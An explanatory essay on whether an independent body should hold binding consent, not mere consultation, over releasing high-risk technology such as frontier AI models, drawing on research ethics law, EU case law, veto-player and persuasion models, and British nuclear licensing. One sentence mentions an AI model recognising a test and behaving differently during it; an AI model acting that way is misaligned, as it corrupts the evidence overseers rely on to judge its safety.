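# Binding consent from an independent body before a high-risk technology is released

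## What is binding consent, and how does it differ from consultation?

Binding consent is a legal arrangement in which a decision cannot lawfully take effect until a separate body has agreed to it. Legislatures have required it for medical research, building permits and international treaties, and in some countries for hazardous products. The body can block the decision by refusing, but it cannot order anyone to go ahead. Consultation is weaker because whoever wants to act must ask for the body's view but may then act against it. Arguments over who should check a dangerous technology before its release are often about which of the two a law provides, and statutes do not always make that clear.

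US rules on research with human subjects are a clear example of binding consent. A university or hospital that wants to run a federally funded or regulated study on people must in most cases submit it to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits. Under section 46.112 of the research regulations, as currently published in the government's online eCFR, the institution's officials may review and reject a study the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB."

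That wording does more than ban overruling a refusal. It covers every study that lacks the board's approval, including one the board has sent back for changes or has not yet looked at. A law's silence rule determines what happens when a body misses its deadline or never answers. Here, the study still cannot go ahead.

In this example the board is the consenting body, and the university is the deciding party, which chooses whether to go ahead once it has consent. The board's approval only permits the research. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines IRB approval as a finding that the research "may be conducted" within the limits set by the board and by other institutional and federal requirements. A dean who thinks an approved study is too expensive can drop it, and the board cannot revive it.

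The board can do more than approve or refuse a study. It can require changes as a condition of approval, and it can later suspend or end an approval if investigators ignore its terms or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Investigators must also submit any change in the study to the board before making it, unless they are removing an immediate hazard to a participant. A federally supported study may not begin until the funding agency has received the institution's certificate of IRB approval. Engineers would call this a hold point, a stage that a project may not pass until the consenting body agrees. Refusing is harder for the board than approving. For studies of minimal risk, a single experienced member can approve on the board's behalf, but only the board itself can refuse, and it must then give written reasons and let the investigator respond.

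The rule has spread well beyond health research. In 1991, HHS and fifteen other agencies adopted identical text, which is why it is called the Common Rule (AmeriCorps, 2022). The Food and Drug Administration's regulations contain the same two sentences, almost word for word, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*. The board's veto is binding only for research the rule covers, however, and the head of a federal department has the final say on whether an activity is covered and can waive the rule for particular studies or whole classes of them.

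### From notification to licence

An outside body can have no say in a decision, full say, or one of several levels in between. The table orders these levels by how much of the decision the body controls, which is not the same as ordering them by safety.

| Arrangement | What the deciding party has to do | Who can stop the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the body, usually before acting | Only the deciding party |
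| Advisory consultation | Ask for the body's view, and wait for it | The deciding party; a court, if the deciding party skipped the consultation |
| Consultation with a duty to give reasons | Ask, wait, and explain any departure from the advice | The deciding party; a court, if the explanation is missing or inadequate |
| Binding consent | Obtain the body's agreement | The deciding party or the consenting body, each on its own |
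| Licence from one authority | Apply, and wait for the authority's decision | The applicant, by dropping the plan, or the authority; no second public body |

The Common Rule contains three of these steps. A department head who wants to waive the rule must normally send advance notice to the Office for Human Research Protections, the unit of HHS that oversees it, and publish the notice with a justification. This is notification, because the paragraph on waivers gives that office no power to block the waiver. Federal agencies may issue guidance on the rule only after consulting the other agencies that have adopted it, "unless such consultation is not feasible", which is advisory consultation with an exception. The board's approval is binding consent, because the institution cannot proceed without it.

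Laws that fall between simple consultation and binding consent vary a good deal. Swiss law requires the lead authority on a project to collect the specialist offices' opinions before it decides. Under court rulings gathered by Omnilex, a Swiss legal database, the lead authority must also hear a specialist office on outsiders' objections that concern that office's field. The law provides a formal conciliation procedure for differences between the offices. The environment office, for example, can therefore make the aviation office listen and try to settle their differences, but it cannot veto the aviation office's decision.

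The line between binding consent and a licence is harder to draw, because a company that needs a licence is in one sense already under binding consent. The company decides whether to build, but it needs the authority's agreement first. The difference is within government, where an authority that grants licences alone needs no other public body's agreement. If that authority misjudges the danger, or wants the industry to grow, no other public body can block the licence. An emergency order, by which a government stops or restricts a product on evidence of danger, is not on this scale, because it needs no prior consent and comes after the product is already in use.

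Binding consent can be arranged in two ways. In one, a company decides and a public body must consent. Most licences are of this kind, and they check the company. In the other, a government agency decides and a second, independent body must consent, which also puts a check on the agency. The American research board is closest to the company arrangement, except that the board may belong to the institution it checks. The rule requires only that at least one member have no other tie to the institution. Proposals for a veto over a technology are often unclear about which arrangement would apply, so readers may misjudge whom the veto would restrain.

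### The words that mark the line

Lawyers in several countries use set terms for consultation and consent that can look confusingly alike. German statutes use *Benehmen* for consultation and *Einvernehmen* for consent, the stronger duty. According to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, a law firm's glossary, *Benehmen* requires the deciding authority to inform the other authority promptly, fully and truthfully and give it reasonable time to comment. The deciding authority does not need the other's approval, though skipping the consultation can be a legal defect.

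In Germany, the federal office that supervises air traffic control sets arrival and departure routes by regulation. Where a regulation is especially important for protecting people from noise, the office must make it in consultation (*Benehmen*) with the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. A legal study published by the agency concludes that practically every such regulation qualifies in a country as densely settled as Germany. The agency therefore has a part in nearly all of these decisions but cannot block any of them. For pesticides, German law has instead provided for the agency's consent (*Einvernehmen*).

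German judges have strengthened the weaker duty that applies to flight paths. Under Federal Administrative Court rulings, the air traffic office may choose a route that exposes residents to unreasonable noise only if it shows that overriding reasons of safe, orderly and smooth traffic rule out any gentler option. For noise that is merely annoying, defensible grounds are enough. This works much like a duty to give reasons, but it depends on how loud the route is, not on whether the environment agency objected, so the agency benefits only indirectly.

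*Einvernehmen* means that the other body has to agree. Its best-known use is in building law, where the municipality must agree to certain projects before the building authority issues a permit. Krüper (2010), in *Das Einvernehmen der Gemeinde nach § 36 BauGB*, explains that without this agreement the authority in principle cannot grant the permit. However, the building supervision authority or a court may substitute its own agreement for the one the municipality withheld. Such a power, by which a minister, committee or court lets a decision proceed despite a refusal, is an override. So even the stronger German term does not guarantee that the consenting body has the final say, which depends on the rest of the statute.

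French administrative law adds different adjectives to the noun *avis* (opinion) to show whether an authority must request an opinion and whether it must follow it. Les Carrés Rouge's *L'essentiel des institutions administratives*, a student textbook, distinguishes three kinds. An *avis facultatif* is one that a body volunteers or that an authority chooses to request. An *avis simple* is compulsory to request, but the authority need not follow it. An *avis conforme* is compulsory both to request and to follow. This last definition is slightly broader than binding consent, because "follow" could also apply to a favourable opinion, whereas for a dangerous technology the important requirement is that the authority follow an unfavourable one.

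In French law, one word can make a council's opinion binding. A group of deputies in the Assemblée nationale once proposed an amendment that only inserted "conforme" after "avis" (opinion) in two paragraphs of a bill, which they said would strengthen the authority of a high council. A minister is free to disregard an *avis simple*, but if the opinion was compulsory, drafters must always cite it and its date in the opening lines of the legal text, under the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Guide de la consultation* (2016).

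The European Parliament is consulted on some decisions and must consent to others. Under the consultation procedure, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must obtain the Parliament's opinion on a proposed law but need not follow it. Under the consent procedure, which the Single European Act of 1986 introduced as "assent", the Council cannot act unless the Parliament agrees. The Parliament can accept or reject a proposal but cannot amend it. The procedure covers, among other things, the admission of new member states, the terms on which a state leaves, and certain international agreements. It closely resembles the American research rule, because the Parliament can keep a country out of the Union but cannot admit one on its own.

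### What happens when the consultation never takes place

The right to be consulted has legal value even when nobody has to follow the advice. A 1979 dispute over a sweetener remains the clearest illustration of this.

Isoglucose is a sugar made from cereals. In October 1978 the European Court of Justice struck down a levy on its producers because it treated them and sugar producers unequally. In March 1979 the Commission, which drafts European laws, responded by proposing production quotas. The treaty required the Parliament's opinion. The Council asked for it that month and said it would welcome an answer in April, because the quotas were to apply from 1 July. The Parliament's agriculture committee reported in May. On 11 May the full Parliament rejected the committee's draft resolution and sent the matter back for reconsideration. That was the last session before Europe's first direct elections,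 and the newly elected Parliament would not sit until 17 July. On 25 June the Council adopted the regulation anyway, noting in the preamble that it had consulted the Parliament but that the Parliament had not delivered an opinion.

Roquette Frères, a French producer with a basic quota of 15,887 tonnes, challenged the regulation in court. The European Court of Justice (1980) rejected all the company's objections to the regulation's content, finding no unequal treatment and nothing disproportionate in the quota. It annulled the regulation only because it had been adopted without the Parliament's opinion. The judges held that consultation lets the Parliament take an effective part in lawmaking and reflects, to a limited degree, the principle that people share in power through an elected assembly. A measure adopted without the required consultation is therefore void. Requesting the Parliament's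 opinion does not meet the requirement unless the Parliament actually gives it.

The Council argued plausibly that the Parliament's own conduct had made the consultation impossible. The judges did not decide whether that could ever be an excuse, because the Council had not tried everything. It had neither invoked the Parliament's urgent procedure nor asked for an extraordinary session, although the Parliament's leadership had twice pointed out that it could.

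The judgment came on 29 October 1980, sixteen months after the Council adopted the regulation and four months after the quota year had ended. The judges also left the Council free to act again. Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 387/81* (1981), dated 10 February 1981, laid down new rules on isoglucose, this time after the Parliament had given its opinion. A body with a right to be consulted can have a decision undone if the deciding party skips it, but it cannot prevent that party from taking the same decision again after consulting it.

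Some people thought at the time that the Parliament could turn the ruling into a veto by never giving its opinion. *Isoglucose case* (2012), Anthony Teasdale's entry in the Penguin Companion to European Union, describes how the Parliament changed its rules in 1981 so that it could hold back its final vote and return a proposal to committee indefinitely if it disliked the Commission's response to its amendments. The tactic had some force because the Council could depart from the Commission's text only by unanimity, so any of the Parliament's amendments that the Commission adopted were hard to remove. But it gave the Parliament real leverage only when the Council was short of time. In a later case about trade preferences that were due to expire at the end of the year, the judges found that the Parliament owed the Council sincere cooperation and had acted unreasonably by twice refusing to give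 its opinion, partly for reasons unconnected with the proposal. After that, Teasdale reports, the Parliament took care not to be seen blocking decisions by withholding its opinion.

Other cases settled what the Parliament must be consulted about. In 1992, in *European Parliament v Council of the European Communities*, the European Court of Justice annulled a regulation because the Council had rewritten its whole scheme after the Parliament gave its opinion, in ways the Parliament had not asked for, and had not consulted it again. A few years later the court annulled a visa regulation for the same reason, but it limited the effects of the annulment and gave the Council a reasonable period to repair the fault. An opinion or a consent applies to a particular text or plan. Under the American research rule, changes to a study likewise go back to the board. For a product that its maker keeps revising,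 a law would have to specify how large a revision requires the body to review it again.

French courts are less strict about missed procedural steps than the European Court of Justice was in the isoglucose case. According to Les Carrés Rouge's *L'essentiel du droit public*, a defect in a preliminary procedure makes a decision unlawful only if it could have influenced the outcome or deprived the people concerned of a safeguard. The value of an advisory right therefore depends partly on how strictly courts enforce it.

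### The terms applied to AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Release means making a model available outside its developer, either through an online service, which the developer can later change or withdraw, or by publishing the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. The developer is normally the deciding party, and a consenting body would be one whose agreement the law required before release. Timing matters a great deal with published weights, because a court ruling sixteen months later, as in the isoglucose case, could declare the release unlawful without undoing it.

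## What does a power to block change that advice does not?

The main reason for wanting a veto is that, unlike advice, it works even when the decision-maker is unconvinced. The drawback is that the consenting body will sometimes block harmless projects. Economists and political scientists have studied this tradeoff with fairly simple models, which also help explain how a body that can only refuse projects ends up shaping the ones it accepts.

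### Two checks in series

People who judge projects accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of the judges changes the mix of these mistakes, comparing two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge in the chain approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a project's backers can try another judge if the first turns it down.

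Suppose two judges each approve 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, and err independently. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, 64% of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% of bad ones get through. In a polyarchy, where either judge's approval is enough, 96% of good projects and 64% of bad ones get through. Neither arrangement is better in general, but a hierarchy suits cases where approving a bad project does much more damage than rejecting a good one.

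Binding consent means a project needs two approvals. Under the American research rule, for example, a study needs approval from both the university's officials and the review board. Since the second approval can only remove projects, it lets fewer bad ones through, but it also stops more good ones unless the second reviewer never rejects a good project.

### A worked example

Suppose, in this invented example, that developers finish 100 AI models, 10 dangerous and 90 safe. On their own, they would catch 6 of the dangerous models and release the other 4, along with 85.5 of the safe ones on average. An independent body then examines every model a developer wants to release, and passes 25% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones.

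If the body has a veto, it stops 3 of the 4 dangerous releases and 8.55 of the 85.5 safe ones. The veto does more good than harm if allowing a dangerous release is more than 2.85 times (8.55 ÷ 3) as bad as blocking a safe one.

Suppose the body can only advise, and developers heed half of its correct warnings and half of its mistaken ones. Advice then stops 1.5 dangerous releases and 4.275 safe ones. Both numbers are half those under the veto, so the break-even ratio is still 2.85. Above that ratio the veto does twice as much net good as the advice, and below it neither is worth having.

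The comparison changes if developers can tell which warnings are right. If they heed 80% of the correct warnings and 20% of the mistaken ones, advice stops 2.4 dangerous releases and only 1.71 safe ones. A veto would stop another 0.6 dangerous releases but also another 6.84 safe ones, so it is worth adding only if a dangerous release does more than 11.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

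Developers may instead heed correct warnings less often than mistaken ones, because the most dangerous models may also be the most capable and therefore the most profitable. If they heed 20% of correct warnings and 50% of mistaken ones, advice stops 0.6 dangerous releases and 4.275 safe ones. It is then worth having only if a dangerous release does more than about 7.1 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

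| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Cost ratio above which the veto does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 4 | 85.5 | 2.85 |
| Advice, half of all warnings heeded | 2.5 | 81.2 | 2.85 |
| Advice, 80% of right and 20% of wrong warnings heeded | 1.6 | 83.8 | 11.4 |
| Advice, 20% of right and 50% of wrong warnings heeded | 3.4 | 81.2 | 1.8 |
| Veto | 1 | 77.0 | – |

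The last column follows from a general formula. If the deciding party heeds a share *r* of the right warnings and a share *w* of the wrong ones, the veto beats advice when the cost ratio is above 2.85 × (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *r*). Advice is better only where the deciding party can tell good warnings from bad and wants to act on the difference. Both conditions are hard to meet. A developer that misjudged the model before the warning came must then judge the warning well, and a developer that earns the profit while strangers bear most of the harm has a reason to judge it badly.

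How much worse a dangerous release is than a blocked safe one matters at least as much as the quality of the advice. The veto does better than discerning advice when that ratio is above 11.4. Someone who thinks a dangerous release could kill thousands of people will put the ratio far higher and will want the veto even over a well-run advisory system. Someone who expects an embarrassing recall at worst may not. At a ratio of 10, discerning advice is slightly better, with total harm equal to 17.7 blocked safe releases against 18.55 for the veto. At 100, the veto is far better, at about 109 against 162.

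The break-even point also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous and all the pass rates stayed the same, the veto would stop 0.3 dangerous releases and 9.4 safe ones, and the ratio would have to exceed 31. This is a fair argument against requiring consent for every small model, since most of the releases the body stopped would be harmless.

Adding more bodies brings diminishing returns. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gain from more evaluations against their cost to work out how large each kind of organisation should be. In the example, a second consenting body with the same pass rates would review the remaining 1 dangerous model and 76.95 safe ones. On average it would stop 0.75 dangerous models and 7.7 safe ones, so adding it is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 10.3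 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. For a third body, that ratio would have to be above about 37.

### When both checks rely on the same evidence

The example so far assumes that the body catches three quarters of the dangerous models that got past the developer. This is generous, because those models are likely to be the hardest to spot. If the body reads the same test reports and makes the same mistakes as the developer, it passes all four dangerous models along with all the safe ones, and the second check only delays release.

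Partial overlap is probably more common. Suppose that two of the four dangerous models look harmless to any reader of the file because the tests missed the problem. The body can then catch only three quarters of the other two, which is 1.5 models. If it still refuses one safe model in ten, the break-even ratio doubles to 5.7.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved a related result for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's theorem holds that if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the correct majority verdict. Dietrich and List pointed out that real jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, ten jurors who reason well may all be fooled, and an eleventh will probably be fooled too.

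In a model of juries whose members all see the same evidence, a larger jury interprets that evidence better but cannot correct it. The chance of a correct verdict approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, even a jury of thousands will be right only about nine times in ten. The result concerns majority votes, whereas under a veto both parties must agree to a release, but the limit comes from the evidence and applies to any careful reader of it. A consenting body could refuse more often, but with the same evidence it could not direct the extra refusals at the dangerous models.

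Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before a child receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review that draws on this work, reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of the double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before hearing what the first nurse found. The equivalent for a consenting body would be to run its own tests, or at least choose them, before reading the developer's conclusions.

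An independent body that reviews the same evidence as the developer can still be useful if its interests differ. A developer that profits from a release may accept a one in ten chance of serious harm, while a public body would accept only one in a thousand. A veto lets the body apply its stricter standard to the same facts. Better information and different interests are separate reasons for having a veto, and a body may offer one without the other. When the two sides disagree because their interests differ, they are in effect bargaining.

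### Why a body that can only block still obtains conditions

A consenting body cannot write the proposal. It can only choose between the proposal and what happens if it refuses, and whoever writes the proposal knows this. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out the consequences for local referendums in which officials who want the largest possible budget offer voters a single take-it-or-leave-it figure. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

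Suppose a typical voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes too much and too little equally. If rejecting a proposal means spending falls back to 80, this voter will accept anything up to 120. If the fallback is zero, and the schools would have to close, the same voter will accept up to 200. The worse the fallback is for the people with the veto, the more the proposer can extract from them. Romer and Rosenthal drew the conclusion, which they called seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking, because a modest guaranteed budget removes the threat of having none. They suggested Oregon as a test, since school districts there needed voters' approval only above a legal limit. The limit had grown by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely between districts.

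The same reasoning applies to the release of a dangerous technology. The possible outcomes can be scored from 0, for no release, to 10, for publishing a model's weights with no restrictions. Online services fall in between, with lower scores for closer monitoring. The developer wants 10. The body's first choice is 3, a closely monitored service, and it prefers outcomes closer to 3 over those further away.

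If the body can only advise, a developer it fails to persuade goes to 10. With a veto, the body can keep the outcome at 0, but it prefers anything between 0 and 6, so the developer proposes something just under 6. The veto moves the outcome by about four points even though the body writes no conditions. The body may seldom refuse anything, because developers adjust their proposals before submitting them, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that a veto is weak.

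The body's leverage depends on how content it is with a refusal. If it wanted the product so badly that it found the developer's preferred terms no worse than no release, the developer could get nearly everything. The developer can also come under pressure, as the Council did when the European Parliament held back its opinion close to a deadline.

It also matters who makes the final offer. Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that the party making a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite among the outcomes the other side would accept. He argues that this gives the American Congress more influence over legislation than the president, who in most cases can only sign or veto Congress's bill. In the release example, if the body can say that it will consent only to a monitored service, the developer accepts because it prefers any release to none, and the outcome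 is 3 instead of 6. A statute that lets the body attach conditions to its consent, as the American research rule does, therefore gives it a good deal more power than one that allows only yes or no.

Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes all of them will accept. Until the Single European Act took effect, for example, the member states in the Council decided by unanimity in practice, so every government was a veto player. Tsebelis notes that once a qualified majority was enough, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

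An extra veto player does not always make a difference. Tsebelis shows that one whose views lie between those of the others is "absorbed", meaning that it blocks only what they would already block. Suppose a licensing authority with an ideal of 3 must already approve the release. Adding a body with an ideal of 5 changes nothing, because it would accept everything the authority accepts. A body with an ideal of 2 would lower the limit from 6 to 4. The absorption result holds only when everyone knows what each proposal would lead to. Where the judges can be mistaken, as in the two-check model, a body with exactly the authority's views can still be useful by catching the authority's errors.

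A veto also does little if there is a way around it. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that France's right-wing majority wanted, the majority introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary bills, which he could not block. Similarly, if a law required consent for one form of release but not another, developers could avoid the requirement by choosing the other form.

A veto favours the status quo, and whether that is good depends on what the status quo is, a point Tsebelis calls a tautology that people often ignore. Before a technology is released, the status quo is its absence, so a veto protects the public from a mistaken release. Once the product is on sale, requiring a body's consent to withdraw it or tighten the rules would protect the product instead. A veto also cannot correct the mistake of holding back a safe technology. In the worked example, developers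 drop 4.5 safe models out of excessive caution, and the consenting body cannot bring any of them back.

### How an applicant can steer the evidence

The consenting body usually depends on evidence that the applicant has produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this dependence can matter a great deal even if the applicant never lies or hides anything. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect.

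The prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation but may choose which investigation to run. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it incriminates those 30 and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge, who knows all this, sees an even chance of guilt and convicts all 60. The judge is then right in 70 cases, the same number as if everyone had been acquitted without an investigation.

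The same thing can happen with the 89.5 models that developers want to release in the worked example. Suppose the body counts one dangerous release as badly as 45 blocked safe ones, and has no tests of its own. Without evidence it refuses everything, because 4 dangerous models at 45 each outweigh 85.5 safe ones. The developers then choose a test that every safe model passes and that catches, on average, 2.1 of the 4 dangerous ones. The 85.5 safe models and 1.9 dangerous ones that pass exactly balance under the body's weighting (1.9 × 45 = 85.5). If the body approves them, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a judge on the borderline would, the developers have no reason to use a test that catches more, and the body is no better off than if it had blocked everything.

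Selecting the data is a cruder method. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing a researcher could use private information to choose which sample to show an evaluator. The researchers always benefited from this ability, and the evaluators often did not respond as the theory predicted. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would distort the evidence even if the developer had chosen the tests fairly.

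The body's options depend on its powers over the research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that tests a product step by step at its own expense, with the results open to all. Each result raises or lowers the shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company gains equally from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approval if it is good and loses if it is bad. The company stops testing when the estimate is high enough for approval, or so low that the remaining chance of approval is not worth the cost of another test.

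How likely a model must be to be safe before the regulator approves it depends on the rules. If the regulator must answer a single request with yes or no, it approves as soon as approval does slightly more good than harm on average. For a regulator with a cost ratio of 45, meaning it weighs the harm of releasing an unsafe model 45 times as heavily as the benefit of releasing a safe one, that threshold is a 97.8% chance that the model is safe. The company stops testing once it reaches the threshold, since further results could only hurt it.

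If the regulator can send the company back for more tests, it will, because the tests cost it nothing and it gains nothing yet from approving a borderline product. This raises the standard for approval, which lowers the company's chances. The company therefore gives up sooner when early results disappoint, and some good products never reach the regulator.

Henry and Ottaviani proved that the regulator and the company both do better when the regulator fixes its standard in advance than when it decides case by case. The regulator chooses a more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on, because a slightly lower standard does it little harm and keeps the company testing after bad results. The regulator has to be held to its promise, though, because once the evidence reaches the standard it would prefer to ask for more.

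They match these arrangements to periods in the history of American drug law. In the early twentieth century, companies largely decided when to sell a drug. A council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse it but could not ask for more research. After more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, Congress in 1938 required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments allowed the agency to set standards in advance for each stage of testing.

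Their ranking of the arrangements is less favourable to strong regulators than this history might suggest. If research were free and delay harmless, fixing the standard in advance would be ideal, and the single request would let too many harmful drugs through. If research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, the single request is best, because the company gives up less easily and good products arrive sooner. The ranking gives the company's gains the same weight as the regulator's, and counts harm to outsiders only as far as the regulator does. The regulator can still refuse under the single request, so high research costs weaken the case for letting it demand ever more evidence, but not the case for a veto over the final decision.

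## Which laws already let an independent body block a dangerous technology?

Several laws already let an independent body stop a hazardous activity. British nuclear licensing lets a public regulator stop a company, the Euratom Treaty lets an EU institution stop a member state, and the EU's medical device rules let a medicines authority stop an organisation from certifying a product. These bodies have a say only in the circumstances the law describes, whereas the regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model rules on every product. Much of the veto's value depends on how the law describes those circumstances and who decides whether a case fits.

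### Hold points at British nuclear sites

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory safety regulator. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and licences typically carry the same 36 conditions. ONR can grant a licence well before building starts and then control the later steps one at a time through hold points. Typical hold points in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) include pouring the first structural concrete of a building that matters to nuclear safety, bringing in fuel for commissioning, and starting the reactor's first chain reaction.

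In ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), most of the conditions that create hold points follow one pattern. The operator must, where appropriate, divide construction, modification or decommissioning into stages. "Where ONR so specifies", the operator may not start the work or move to the next stage without ONR's consent. Condition 30 applies a similar rule to reactors that have shut down for periodic maintenance. ONR therefore chooses which steps need its consent and does not have to require it for routine work. It can also change or withdraw a consent it has given.

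ONR sometimes sets a hold point while a plant is still under construction and contains nothing radioactive, because an early design choice may rule out a safer one later.

Hold points differ in legal force. In ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, "primary powers" are written into the licence conditions, and an operator that doesn't comply with them commits an offence. "Derived powers" come from the operator's own written procedures, which let ONR hold up certain work. ONR uses them because they are more flexible, but they have no statutory basis. If an operator ignored a hold point set under derived powers, ONR would consider using its primary powers, which include ordering a plant to shut down, after which it may not restart without consent.

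The licence also requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of its operations. The operator may reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR that it intends to and why, and ONR can still block the work.

### The Hunterston B restarts

ONR used both kinds of hold point at Hunterston B, a Scottish power station run by EDF. Each of its two reactors had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation shrinks and cracks the bricks late in a reactor's life. If the channels distorted badly enough, control rods might jam or the gas might no longer cool the fuel properly.

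EDF's safety case for Reactor 3, the set of documents justifying its operation, set an operational allowance of 350 cracked bricks and an upper limit of 700. In March 2018 an inspection found more than 350, though well under 700. The reactor stayed shut while EDF prepared a new safety case, which it submitted on 17 June 2019. That summer Colin Weir, the station's director, told local representatives that the target for restarting was 1 October.

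That would have allowed three and a half months, and ONR's guide for inspectors gives three months as the usual planning period. The review took more than fourteen months. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1*, the report accepting the graphite case, is dated 27 August 2020. EDF used some of that time to gather more evidence for the case, inspecting ten more channels in April 2020.

According to ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 3 Periodic Shutdown 2019* (2020), Reactor 3 needed ONR's agreement to the graphite case before it could restart. It also needed ONR's formal consent under condition 30, because it had been through its three-yearly maintenance shutdown. In November 2019 ONR told the station that the maintenance was satisfactory apart from a few outstanding items, but that consent to restart still depended on the graphite case. By the time ONR gave both permissions, the reactor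 had been shut for about 29 months, and it could then run for about six months.

Reactor 4 shut down for inspection in October 2018. Its cracking was within the existing limits, but EDF needed a new safety case to keep running it. EDF asked to run it for about four months, and ONR agreed in August 2019. The reactor ran until December, and EDF inspected the core again in January and February 2020. ONR then placed a hold point on the next restart and lifted it in September, about seven months after the inspections. ONR could move faster than on Reactor 3 because its civil engineering and fault specialists found that their work on that reactor applied equally to Reactor 4.

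| ONR's permission | Reactor | Limit on total energy produced (terawatt-days) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | Four months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | Six months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | Six months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | Six months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | Six months |

ONR's *Agreement to EC 367341* (2020) gives the figures behind the September permission. At a 99.9% confidence level, EDF predicted that Reactor 4 would have up to 767 cracked bricks after six months. Earlier analysis had shown that the core could tolerate 1,331. Most of the 767 would have cracks narrower than 6 mm and would behave much like intact bricks. At most 74 would be split by two or more cracks, which is more serious. EDF added 100 for bricks that might split during a severe earthquake. The total of 174 was below the tolerable level of 300.

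ONR did not have to take EDF's predictions on trust, because its independent advisers had made their own and reached similar results.

EDF had proposed the running periods, and it may have asked only for what it expected to get, as the proposer does in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Its prediction for twelve months, 936 cracked bricks, was also within the tolerable range, but the shorter permission required it to inspect the core and justify itself again after six. ONR (2021) announced that the April 2021 permissions were the last before the station began removing its fuel. ONR allowed every restart in the table, and its veto affected EDF through the long review and the short permissions.

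The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cannot make EDF run a reactor. As well as refusing permission, it can order an operator to carry out tests, shut down a plant or begin decommissioning it. These powers may change because the government is considering the recommendations of a task force on nuclear regulation that reported in November 2025, and ONR expects that the government's response could bring significant changes.

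### Article 34 and the French nuclear tests

Article 34 of the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) requires a member state planning "particularly dangerous experiments" on its territory to take extra health and safety measures and first obtain the European Commission's opinion on them. That opinion is advisory. If the experiments are liable to affect the territory of other member states, the state also needs the Commission's assent, which is binding. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 34 to block an experiment that puts only the state's own residents at risk.

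On 13 June 1995 France announced that it would resume nuclear testing at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia, after a pause since 1991. The nearest territory of another member state was Pitcairn, a British island about 800 km away. Tahiti, about 1,200 km away, was French. At the end of July the European Parliament asked the Commission to make sure France complied with Article 34.

French and Commission experts met on 25 August, and France carried out the first test on 5 September. The next day Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, told the Parliament that the Commission could not yet say whether the article applied. Commission inspectors visited from 18 to 29 September. They found radiation monitoring generally satisfactory but stressed that France had kept them out of some facilities and withheld some information. France carried out the second test on 1 October, two days before the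 inspectors published their report.

The Commission still lacked the information it needed. The Independent reported in October on a draft letter that gave France five days to hand over geological and radiation data, and in any case required the data before any further test. France sent more data on 17 October, and the Commission's own institute in Karlsruhe supported the French data. On 23 October, four days before the third test, the Commission decided that Article 34 did not apply.

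The European Commission accepted that Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty covered military experiments and that a nuclear explosion could be "particularly dangerous". It took that phrase to mean a perceptible risk of significant exposure of workers or the public to radiation. It concluded that exposure from France's nuclear tests would stay within the basic safety standards even in the worst case, so France needed neither the Commission's opinion nor its assent.

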